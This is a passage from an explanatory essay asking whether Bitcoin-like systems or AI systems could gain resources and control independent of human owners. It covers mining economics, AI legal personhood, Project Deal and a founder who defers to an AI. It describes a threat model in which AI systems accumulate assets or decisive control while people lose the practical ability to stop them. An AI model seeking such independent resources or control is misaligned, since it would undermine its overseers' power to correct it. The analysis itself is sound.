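Bitcoin has been paying for its own upkeep since 2009. In *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016), the cryptographer Ralph Merkle called it the first example of a new form of life. "It lives because it can pay people to keep it alive," he wrote, adding that it can do so because it performs a service people are willing to pay for.

The payments work through mining, in which computers around the world compete to solve a puzzle. About every ten minutes, one of them wins and adds a batch of transactions to Bitcoin's public record. The winner receives new bitcoins and any fees attached to the transactions. If more computers join, the software makes the puzzle harder, so the number of new coins stays the same while electricity use goes up.

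The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that Bitcoin used about 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of nearly 16 gigawatts and roughly 0.5% of the world's consumption. This use changes with the price of bitcoin. Miners currently receive 3.125 new bitcoins for each block of transactions, or about 164,000 a year, which would be worth $16.4 billion at a price of $100,000 each. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 138 terawatt-hours would cost $6.9 billion, leaving the rest for machines, buildings and profit. If the price of bitcoin halved, miners with expensive electricity or old machines would have to switch off.

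Bitcoin therefore obtains as much power as a large industry without any intelligence or an owner who has to approve the bill. This is consistent with the claim, even though a bitcoin can't feed anyone or keep them warm, because the power still depends on what people want. Miners pay for electricity in dollars and other ordinary currencies, so somebody has to buy their coins. Some buyers want to send money abroad or protect their savings from inflation or a government they distrust, and many hope to get rich. The demand for electricity thus comes from wants for safety, comfort and status. If people stopped wanting the coins, Bitcoin could go on issuing them, but miners could no longer sell them to pay for electricity.

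Merkle's comparison of Bitcoin with life is also limited, because Bitcoin cannot save up, move its electricity to another use or decide to grow. An AI system that earned as much might be able to do all three. But issuing its own currency would not be enough to earn that much, because people would have to want that currency too, as they wanted GOAT for a few weeks.

### Whose money is it?

None of the AI systems in these experiments owned what they raised. The donations went to Save the Children, and the shops belonged to the people who set them up. In most countries, an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or make a contract in its own name. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood.

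*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways the law could deal with AI systems that trade. One is to register each system to a person or company that answers for everything it does. This keeps ownership with people, but the law seldom holds anyone responsible for actions they could not have foreseen or prevented. An owner who has told a system only to "go make $1 million" may foresee little of what it does.

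The other possibility is to treat AI systems somewhat like corporations, which can sue and be sued. A court could then order a system to pay for the harm it caused, but only if the system had assets to seize. Hadfield and Koh point out that the law would therefore have to let it hold assets in its own name. A reform meant to make AI systems accountable could create the independent owners that a machine economy needs, though courts would be able to seize their assets.

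The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law may already allow something similar. A person could set up a company whose founding agreement requires it to act on a program's decisions, then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many states dissolve a company that stays without members for long. Someone would also have to provide the initial money and give up any claim to it, which few investors would do.

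An AI system can control some money without owning any. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a user told the Claude agent trading on their behalf that it could buy one thing for under $5 as a gift to itself. The agent chose 19 ping-pong balls and offered $3 for them, but the user had set the limit and could have changed it at any time.

The claim relies on people's power to change the limit, and they can give up that power without any change in the law. Suppose a founder with a controlling stake in a company does whatever its AI system recommends, because the recommendations have always made money. The founder still owns the shares and can refuse, but the system now decides how the company spends its income. To stop it, the other shareholders would have to notice, object and win a vote.
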